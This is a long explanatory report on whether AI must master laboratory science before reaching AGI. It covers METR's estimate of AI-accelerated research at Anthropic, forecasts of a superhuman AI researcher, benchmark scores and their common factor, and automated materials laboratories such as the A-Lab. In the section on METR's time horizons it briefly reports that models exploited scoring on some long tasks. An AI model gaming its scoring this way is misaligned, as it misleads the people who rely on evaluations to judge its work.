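METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

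The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusions.

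Even so, a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling implies about researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose that more computing power for training and better software each contributed half of earlier progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, so tripling that progress without more computing power for experiments takes nine (three squared) times as much work. The easy ideas also run out sooner. Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

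METR's finding is also evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two models, in which researchers' work can't replace experiments. If that model were right, extra work from AI should have made little difference.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

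All this is good evidence that AI can help improve AI before it can run a chemistry laboratory, but much weaker evidence about whether the improved AI will be good at chemistry. As Lorica notes, many of the tasks behind METR's estimate have clear answers, and the result may not apply to more complicated work.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's November update. Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. He had also given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

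They extrapolated several trends. If AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, keeps improving at the recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they work point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

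These trends all come from inside AI companies. The forecasters didn't include how often a predicted crystal forms or how many samples a robot can make in a day. Their results can't show that physical science is unnecessary, since the forecasters assumed this when they chose what to measure. That assumption is reasonable for a superhuman AI researcher, whose job involves no chemistry, but more doubtful for an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

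The group was too optimistic about AI progress in general and then too pessimistic about how soon AI would speed it up. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By their November estimate, however, AI's speed-up of AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

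### AGI first, then everything else

Hassabis's original plan for DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then use it on everything else, follows a similar order. The company started the second step before finishing the first, with AlphaFold and GNoME. But both are narrow systems, and using narrow AI in science early is compatible with the plan as long as general intelligence doesn't depend on that work.

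In this plan, experiments limit what an AGI can achieve and how soon, but not whether it arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early version of this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, all working at once, and asked what they still could not do quickly.

Drawing on economics, Amodei argued that extra intelligence may add little when something else is scarce, just as an extra worker adds little to a farm that is short of land. Some research is slow because cells and animals grow at their own speed, and he put materials science in the same category. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better until someone built a bigger accelerator. The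 other limits he listed were systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that slow people down, and the laws of physics.

He still predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. He thought AI would gradually get around the obstacles, for example by designing more informative experiments. The AI he imagined could also direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. But he assumed its intelligence from the start and discussed laboratories only when describing what it could do.

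According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Google DeepMind has since set up an institute to discuss what follows AGI, which the company considers close. One of the institute's essays, *What comes after AGI?* by Genewein (2026), describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, shifts to new kinds of technology, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Physical science isn't a separate route, although new data could come from experiments and new technology could include new hardware. In both cases, laboratories would be helping AI that had already reached AGI to advance further.

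If this view is right, companies that build automated laboratories now are preparing for AGI, even if they don't intend to. The A-Lab can make at most 200 samples a day. An AGI that chose experiments ten times as well as another planner could learn as much from those 200 samples as the other would from 2,000, but it would still need more furnaces to make 2,000. Buildings, robots and trained staff take time to assemble, so a company that expects AGI within two years has a reason to start early.

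Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain. This is consistent with preparing for AGI, but also with simply wanting to find useful materials using the AI it already has. The founders of Periodic Labs, by contrast, say their models need the company's laboratory in order to learn.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI is close to automating its own research. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use easy-to-check tasks, so AI could improve rapidly on these tests and still be poor at research as a whole.

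Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. In one, the agents had to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents can't yet do such research, and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

This doesn't contradict METR's estimate. AI could make Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive by writing their code and running their experiments, while people still chose the questions and noticed when a result made no sense. The dispute is about how long people will still be needed for those tasks. Peer review is an imperfect test, since reviewers disagree and a useful change to a training method might make a dull paper. But a clear rejection is still a reason not to assume that AI will soon go from speeding up coding to doing research independently.

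A materials project also combines checkable and open-ended work. A laboratory can measure when a sample starts to superconduct, but a chemist has to judge which family of compounds to spend the next year on. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI research loses some of its head start, because it needs the same kind of judgement. That would probably delay AGI, but it wouldn't make chemistry a necessary step. Developers could try to improve AI's judgement by training it on other long projects, such as running a business or maintaining a large program.

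Kapoor and colleagues also respond to the view that experiments will limit what AGI achieves. They agree that clinical trials, and not just drug discovery, hold back new medicines, but they object to ending the discussion there without asking whether researchers could do more of the testing on computers and whether regulators could work differently. One could ask the same questions about qualifying new materials.

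### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance.

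They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In this "software-only singularity", each generation of AI would use the same resources more efficiently, and the gains would continue for a long time before running out. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. His doubts are mostly about computing power and data in general. Even if he is right that fresh data matter a lot, they could come from offices, factories and users as well as laboratories.

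Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He accepts that today's models need too much data to learn something new, but he expects this weakness to disappear quickly once AI does the research, leaving systems that learn fast from all sorts of experience.

Patel has argued for a year and a half that poor learning makes today's models less useful at work, but he also expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

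### Whether AI research skill extends to physical problems

Even a superb AI researcher might be a poor chemist, as Fedus would expect.

One reply is that skill at AI research carries over to physical science by itself, because planning an experiment, working out why one failed and deciding when to give up are much the same in both fields. The other is that the skill doesn't have to carry over, because a company with thousands of automated researchers could set some of them to build a model that is good at chemistry, as human AI researchers did for proteins.

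The second reply seems stronger, but it again raises the question of whether there is enough data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Chemists have no comparable record of which recipes fail to make which solids. An AI doing research might get further than people have with published papers and simulations, or invent a method that learns from far fewer examples. If neither is enough, it will need a laboratory and will have to wait for experiments to finish, as human chemists do.

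That would be a serious problem for forecasts that AI will beat every expert by the end of 2027. It would be less serious for forecasts of AGI if AGI requires the ability to learn ordinary research, because an AI could have that ability before it had handled a sample.

### What each side would expect by 2028

If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, AI companies will hardly need human researchers by the start of 2028. By then, AI may also be better than top experts at most white-collar work, including the planning and interpretation that materials scientists do. But laboratories would still have only about as many furnaces as people had already ordered, so new materials would appear slowly because of a shortage of experiments rather than good ideas.

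Erdil expects impressive but more limited progress. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online game shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median estimate for full automation is 2040, so he presumably expects people to still be doing important parts of AI research in 2028. Kapoor and colleagues' view implies that scores on checkable tasks will have kept rising, but expert reviewers will still find serious faults in research that agents do alone.

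Fedus and Çubuk would expect models that practise in laboratories to be well ahead at materials discovery by then, even if other companies' models had become much better at AI research. That lead alone wouldn't show that AGI needs laboratories. Stronger evidence would be an AI that had taken over nearly all of a company's AI research but, even after months of laboratory experience, still couldn't diagnose a failed synthesis as well as a good graduate student. If it instead matched the student within a few weeks of getting access to a furnace and a diffractometer, that would suggest that it had developed general ability first and then applied it to chemistry.

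## What measurements of AI progress show about chemistry and materials

Claims about how fast AI is improving usually rest on benchmarks, which are standard tests given to many models. Scores on the best-known benchmarks have risen very quickly. How much we can infer from this rise about progress in materials science depends on what the tests contain and how researchers score them.

The table lists eight prominent tests. Most of the September 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch page for that model.

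| Test | What a model does | Earlier score | Latest score | Chemistry content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers multiple-choice science questions | 39% (GPT-4, on a larger set) | 96.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) | Nearly half |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers short questions in over 100 subjects | Below 10% (at release, January 2025) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | About 7% |
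| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out unfamiliar games | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None |
| METR's time horizon | Completes software tasks | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | None |
| FrontierScience, research questions | Solves pieces of research problems in writing | – | 25% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | One of three subjects |
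| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific computing tasks | 30.0% (Claude Opus 5, August 2026) | 68.1% (GPT-6 Astra, released September 2026) | One of many fields |
| TheoPhysEval | Does calculations in theoretical physics | – | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | Four problems on electronic structure |

None of the eight involves a physical experiment, such as choosing a furnace temperature, waiting for the sample and checking whether the temperature was a good choice.

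### Exam questions

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology that are hard to answer with a search engine. According to *ChemArgus* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65% on the 448-question version, while GPT-4 scored 39%. Developers now mostly use the Diamond subset of 198 questions. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the evaluator no longer gives the test to new models because scores have so little room left to improve.

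Of the 198 Diamond questions, 93 are about chemistry. A score of 96.4% means about seven wrong answers. Even if all seven were in chemistry, the model would have answered about 92% of the chemistry questions correctly, so exam chemistry is clearly not limiting the best models.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is broader and harder. Its 2,500 questions include some on materials science and chemical engineering, and a second AI model checks whether the final answer matches the official one. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found wrong official answers and problems of wording or format among the chemistry questions, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 65% and 100% is due to the models' errors.

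Both tests score only the final answer. *ChemArgus* criticizes such tests for showing that a model got a chemistry problem wrong but not where it went wrong. When a synthesis fails, a chemist needs to know where the error is.

### Games and software tasks

FrontierMath poses original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and has nothing to do with materials.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to experimental science. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must discover what the controls do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human standard set by about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In one maze game, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to model the moving guards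 and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

That looks like a small piece of scientific method, but the games are much tidier than a laboratory, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and the result appears at once. Prein and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't measure the samples that stuck to their crucibles. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes.

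METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them, then fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

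Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and as of October 2026 it had not published figures for most of the newest models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring.

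METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of a chemist's work. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Laboratory chemistry could therefore be on the same trend but years behind, and METR's main figure wouldn't show it.

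### Scientific work on a computer

OpenAI released FrontierScience, a test with over 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. Former science olympiad medallists and coaches wrote one set of questions, and 45 researchers wrote the other. The olympiad questions have short answers, while an AI grader marks the research questions against a list of criteria. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. OpenAI acknowledged that the test leaves out experimental procedures, according to BestHub's *GPT-5 Leads as OpenAI Unveils FrontierScience*. The company also did some selection against its own models in choosing questions, which would have lowered their scores.

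Terminal-Bench-Science tests AI agents on tasks from scientists' own research, such as fitting a model to data or running a simulation, rather than on questions. The agent works inside a sealed software environment, and a program tests what it produces. Agents may analyse existing measurements, but they can't request new ones. Terminal-Bench's stated aim is for agents to free scientists for the work that most needs human judgement, including forming hypotheses and interpreting results, so even a perfect score would leave that work to scientists.

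Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science have risen quickly. The best model at the August 2026 launch completed 30% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* later listed Astra at 68.1%, plus or minus about three points. It also listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%, compared with 52.6% in OpenAI's table, so small differences between published scores mean little.

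Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The problems closest to materials science are four on electronic structure, which DFT is used to calculate, and five on quantum phases of matter. Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The team had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Without internet access, Astra still solved 46.

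Chandra and colleagues don't think this makes Astra a physicist. Before there is an answer to check, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems get stuck on uninteresting details. Agents are also bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard.

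### What it means for scores to rise together

If models that are better at mathematics are also better at everything else, researchers may not need to test chemistry separately. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure an ability unrelated to the others, or one general ability might explain everything the benchmarks have in common.

Suppose four models take tests in mathematics, coding and chemistry, and the chemistry scores turn out in one of two ways.

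| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Chemistry, case 1 | Chemistry, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 55% | 25% | 15% |
| D | 90% | 70% | 30% | 25% |

In case 1, one number per model predicts every score exactly. If A, B, C and D get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, each extra point adds 20 percentage points to the mathematics score, 15 to coding and five to chemistry. Statisticians call such a number a common factor. In case 2, the common factor predicts mathematics and coding scores but not chemistry scores, which have zero correlation with the other tests.

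In case 2, the common factor still accounts for two-thirds of the variation once the three tests are put on the same scale, because two of the three follow it. A large common factor therefore doesn't prove that every skill follows it. Models can also be weak at a skill that does follow the factor. In case 1, chemistry follows it perfectly, yet the best model scores only 30%.

Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together. The research institute Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Scores on human cognitive tests correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 421 versions of AI models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 74.5% of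 the variation the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of all variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Some of this correlation comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children for a similar reason, since both increase with age. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share fell by about 15 percentage points, to just under 60%.

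Some results also suggest that benchmark scores reflect more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, smaller pattern, common in Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Several factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did, at least with the simpler statistical models that fitted best. Zhu had expected that benchmarks of paid professional work might form their own group, but they did not.

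Epoch's combined index assumes a single ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes scores from 41 benchmarks and gives each model one number, on a scale where GPT-5 is set at 150. The underlying formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a is 0.2, a model at 150 should score 12%, and one at 164, a year later, should score 69%.

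*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model. If every model is bad at laboratory work, a laboratory benchmark would get a high D and count as a hard test of general ability, even if the models scored badly because they all lacked a separate skill. A model that specialises in superconductors could also get a low overall score. Epoch publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but not for chemistry.

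### Whether chemistry follows the common factor

AI models that do better on other tests probably also do better on chemistry exams. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Chemistry makes up nearly half of GPQA Diamond's questions, so the benchmark would be unlikely to fit this pattern so well if chemistry scores varied independently. This evidence is indirect because the analysis uses the total GPQA Diamond score, not a separate chemistry score.

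Models score low on harder chemistry tests. *ChemInsight* (2026), released in November, has 203 questions that were meant to be difficult. The models it tested, including eight recent reasoning models, scored between 11.6% and 27.8% on its measure of scope and between 2.3% and 10.7% on its measure of depth. *ChemInsight* also describes current models as considerably weaker in chemistry than in history or programming. But low scores on such a hard test are compatible with chemistry performance following the common factor, as in case 1.

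OpenAI's figures for medicinal chemistry look more like a real exception. On MedChemBench, an internal test, Astra scored 49.3% and its predecessor 47.4%. Between the same two models, the score on Terminal-Bench-Science nearly tripled. One could conclude that AI is improving quickly in other areas but not in chemistry.

But Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad combination of tests, and its predecessor scored 60.9. General ability barely changed on that measure, so a nearly flat chemistry score is what we would expect if a common factor underlies both. The large gain on Terminal-Bench-Science is the exception. Two models are too few to establish a correlation.

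Tests of physical understanding follow the common factor less closely. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks for "physical AI". The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.49, and it fell to 0.25 when they removed the effect of general ability, so general ability accounts for roughly half of what these benchmarks share. Even these tests consist of questions about pictures and videos, such as where a robot could put down a cup. Tests on real hardware are only starting to appear. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) previewed one that uses robot arms.

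No statistical method can find a skill that none of the tests require. The *ADELE technical blog* says that factor analysis works only if the tests cover all the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to achieve this coverage for people.

### What cheap scoring leaves out

One argument for expecting AGI before automated science is that models went from below expert level to well above it on GPQA, and from 30% to 68% on Terminal-Bench-Science, without first automating materials research. If general ability required laboratory automation, one might expect scores to have stalled by now.

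Defenders of laboratory training can reply that researchers choose tests that are easy to score. Terminal-Bench received 920 proposals for scientific tasks and released 70, after reviewers checked, among other things, that a program could verify each result. Chandra and colleagues found that hard calculations with checkable answers are easy to find in quantum field theory but not in other fields. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

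Cost is a large part of the reason. Each model attempted each of Terminal-Bench's 70 tasks three times, and the 210 runs cost about $7,000 for Claude Opus 5. If every run needed one $300 laboratory experiment, the experiments alone would cost $63,000, and most projects need far more than one.

The choice of tasks also affects how fast AI appears to progress. *General capability*, a forum essay, argues that the models being tested substantially shape the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected tasks that the leading models already solved easily, so the low scores in August were partly by design and left a new model plenty of room to improve.

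The reply succeeds against anyone who infers from these scores that AI will soon be good in a laboratory. But it doesn't show that a separate physical skill exists, because tests that can't detect the lack of such a skill provide no evidence for it. Some of what the tests miss isn't physical, such as choosing a worthwhile question and knowing when to change direction. These abilities are also hard to score in theoretical physics, which involves no laboratory work.

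The first argument holds in a narrower form. AI did not need automated laboratories to reach its present level in mathematics, coding, chemistry exams or scientific computing. This is strong evidence against the view that progress without experiments must soon stop, but weak evidence about whether the resulting models could learn to run a materials project.

### A test that would separate the two readings

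Researchers could extend Zhu's method, which hides a benchmark and predicts its scores, to a real laboratory. They would choose, say, 12 models with a wide range of general ability, none of them trained on laboratory feedback, and add one model that was, along with a group of graduate students. Each would get the same five projects, all aimed at compounds that nobody had reported making, with 50 samples per project in ten batches of five. Technicians would follow every recipe as written, so that robot errors couldn't spoil a good plan. Independent experts would then judge the samples without knowing their source.

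Testing the 12 general models would require 3,000 samples, which would cost $900,000 at $300 each. Before the first batch, the researchers would publish a prediction of each model's laboratory score, calculated from its computer-based scores and adjusted for its release date.

If laboratory skill comes with general ability, the predictions should be roughly right, the best models should do about as well as the students, and the laboratory-trained model should have little advantage over equally capable rivals. If it is a separate skill, the laboratory-trained model should be well ahead, and the others should do badly even if their general scores are high. The comparison with students is essential because a correlation alone would not reveal a weakness shared by all the models. With only twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about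 0.4 to 0.94.

Running the projects one after another would also show whether a model that fails at the first has caught up with the students by the fifth. If an AGI only has to be able to learn research, this matters more than the model's score on the first project.

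## How well AI performs in materials and chemistry laboratories

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison yet, so the evidence comes from separate studies of each stage of discovery, starting with prediction.

### Predicted crystals

Google DeepMind published GNoME in November 2023. A neural network estimated the energies of candidate crystals, and the researchers checked the promising ones with density functional theory and retrained the network on the results. They found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with the materials already in the databases. Only about 380,000 of these stayed on the convex hull when the researchers also compared the new crystals with each other.

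People often quote the larger number. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), for example, credits GNoME with over 2.2 million "new stable" materials. It also mentions more than 45,000 new crystal prototypes, which are new arrangements of atoms rather than known ones with different elements.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list of compounds and found little evidence that they were new, credible and useful all at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). A compound can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, replacing one element in a known crystal with a chemically similar one gives a credible compound, but hardly a new one. A new crystal, in turn, may have no interesting properties.

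Their criticism is a good reason not to call the 380,000 crystals on the list discoveries. But it doesn't show that the energy calculations were wrong, and a list of low-energy crystals can still be a useful starting point.

Attempts by Di Gianluca and colleagues, the Florida group, to make 34 compounds from similar databases give some idea of how reliable predictions of stability are. Eleven of the targets separated into mixtures of other substances. TiPt₅Si formed as predicted, but TiPt₅Ge, which has germanium in place of silicon, did not. Both databases that list the two compounds had given TiPt₅Ge the larger margin of stability.

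A separate model estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. It put the probability above 50% for most of the targets that came out disordered, and at 20% or less for each of the three new compounds. Researchers could therefore use it to avoid many of these failures with little effort. But the model put the risk for GdFeGe₃ at 1%, and that compound still separated into a mixture.

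### The A-Lab and the dispute over its compounds

The A-Lab is the best-known attempt to automate synthesis. In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a claim they later had to correct. Çubuk of Periodic Labs was an author of both this paper and the GNoME paper.

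For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of starting powders based on similar materials, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and two more models analyzed the X-ray patterns. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another algorithm searched for a better route.

The starting powders for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, first formed two other phosphates. Turning those into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, so the reaction had little driving force. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

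Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the A-Lab's compounds were new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements shared positions in the crystal, rather than occupying separate positions as predicted. Chemists had already reported most of the rest.

The A-Lab team's 2026 *Author Correction* says that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The team also re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 successes and judging the other four inconclusive. It dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

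The correction supports the claim that a robotic laboratory can make many of its target compounds, or something close to them, but withdraws the claim that the laboratory discovered dozens of materials.

Other groups' results show how much the success rate depends on the chemistry and on how success is defined. Di Gianluca and colleagues collect most of these results.

| Targets | Tried | Formed | New to science |
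|---|---|---|---|
| One well-understood family of three-element compounds | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues' targets | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| The Florida group's targets | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| The A-Lab's targets | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |

Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced the target compound, so the lab usually needed several attempts even when it succeeded. Models trained on published recipes found working recipes for 30 of the 36 compounds the lab made, and an algorithm that learned from the lab's own results found recipes for the other six.

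Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

### A thousand reactions, most of which failed

The A-Lab's failed experiments may prove more valuable than its successes, since chemists rarely publish failures. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports the results when the lab heated every possible pair of 46 common starting materials, 1,035 pairs in all.

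The team chose temperatures by Tammann's rule, which says that two solids start to react at about two-thirds of the lower melting point. The listed melting points are 811 °C for barium carbonate and 1,843 °C for titanium dioxide. Two-thirds of 811 is 541, which they rounded down to 500 °C. Each sample stayed at its temperature for an hour.

The team could analyse 1,000 of the samples. In 37% nothing happened, and in another 38% one or both powders changed without combining. Only 25% contained a product made from both. A longer wait would probably have raised that figure, but the rule gives too low a temperature for most pairs under these conditions.

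DFT was not a much better guide. The same group's *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) found that the calculated energy of a reaction was not strongly related to whether it happened, and that 43 pairs reacted even though the calculations gave no reason to expect it.

The group then combined its results with published recipes and trained a simple statistical model on three properties of each pair. On 26 reactions whose starting temperatures were known from other measurements, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule, so the extra data from failed reactions helped. Adding 29 more properties, which a language model had helped devise, did not improve the model.

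The robotic experiments still required expert judgement. Two people independently scored the analysis of each of the 1,351 X-ray scans, and a third person settled disagreements. When the software had identified the wrong substances, someone redid the analysis by hand.

### Reading an X-ray pattern

*CrystalXRD-Bench* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general AI models can do part of that work. Each peak in an X-ray pattern comes from one or more sets of parallel planes of atoms, which crystallographers label with three or four whole numbers. The models had to list every set of planes that contributed to the tallest peak.

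For each of 250 simulated patterns, a model received a picture of the pattern, the chemical formula and a file giving the positions of the atoms. The score is the number of correct labels in the answer divided by the number of different labels in the answer and the solution together. If the solution has two labels and a model gives both plus two wrong ones, it scores 2/4, or 0.5.

GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models, with an average score of 0.59, and got 37.6% of the patterns exactly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50. It found more of the correct labels than GPT-5.4, but listed about five labels per pattern, while the average solution had 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came last with 0.21, partly because 35 of its answers were in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The researchers work for Alibaba, whose own model came fourth.

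These models are several versions old, and each was tested only once. The test requires reading a diffraction peak to within a tenth of a degree, which takes more than knowing the theory. *OPENXRD* (2025), by Vosoughi, Shahnazari and colleagues, instead uses multiple-choice questions about diffraction.

The low scores are still informative, because the file of atomic positions contains everything needed to find the answer. The researchers produced the solutions with free software, so a model that could run the same software might get nearly all of them right. Real samples are harder because they can contain unknown impurities and the chemist doesn't start with the correct structure. Periodic Labs' model Neon is meant for patterns from real samples.

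### Material Discovery Bench

In August 2026, Discovered Materials published results from Material Discovery Bench, which tests both prediction and synthesis planning. A model searches for an insulator that could carry heat out of stacked chips, using 30 million to 100 million tokens per run.

Besides the required thermal conductivity (above 20 W/m·K) and dielectric constant (below 10), a candidate needs:

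- a Young's modulus, which measures resistance to stretching, of at least 20 gigapascals
- a shear modulus, which measures resistance to twisting, of at least 6 gigapascals
- dynamic stability, meaning that small vibrations don't make the crystal change into something else.

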